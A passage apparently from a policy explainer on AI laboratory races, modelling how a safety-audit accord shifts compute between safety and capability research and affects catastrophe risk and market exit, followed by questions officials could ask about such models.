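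Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves each laboratory free to choose how much compute to spend on capability research. Getting ahead is worth as much as before, so three racing laboratories still spend half their compute on capability research. The audits could lead them to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, about as much as if one of the three had left. But they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. If they did the same amount of safety research under a common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4%.

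This conclusion assumes that the audits change only safety effort. If a board committee delayed a model after a bad audit, the accord would also affect speed. Nothing in its text requires such a delay, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well the controls work.

A binding version could also reduce the number of developers, even if nobody intended it to. A firm that raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute without cutting anything else would need 27% more compute. If compute made up half of its fixed cost, that cost would rise by about 13%. In the five-firm example before the slump, D could bear a rise of only 9%, so it would leave, while A, B and C would stay.

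### Questions to ask about a model

Before relying on a model's advice about a failing developer, an official could ask:

- Which firm leaves, and how close is its best model to the leader's?
- Who gets its staff, its chips and its customers, and what evidence supports each answer?
- What makes the leader spend a longer lead on safety instead of on growth?
- Does the danger add up across developers, or does it come from the least careful one?
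- Can rivals or outside evaluators catch a developer's mistakes, and would they share its blind spots?
- If the choice turns out badly, what would it cost to create a new competitor, and would a later government pay?
- Does the recommendation survive a different contest rule and a different number of firms?
- Would the law allow it, and does whoever is offering the advice stand to gain from it?
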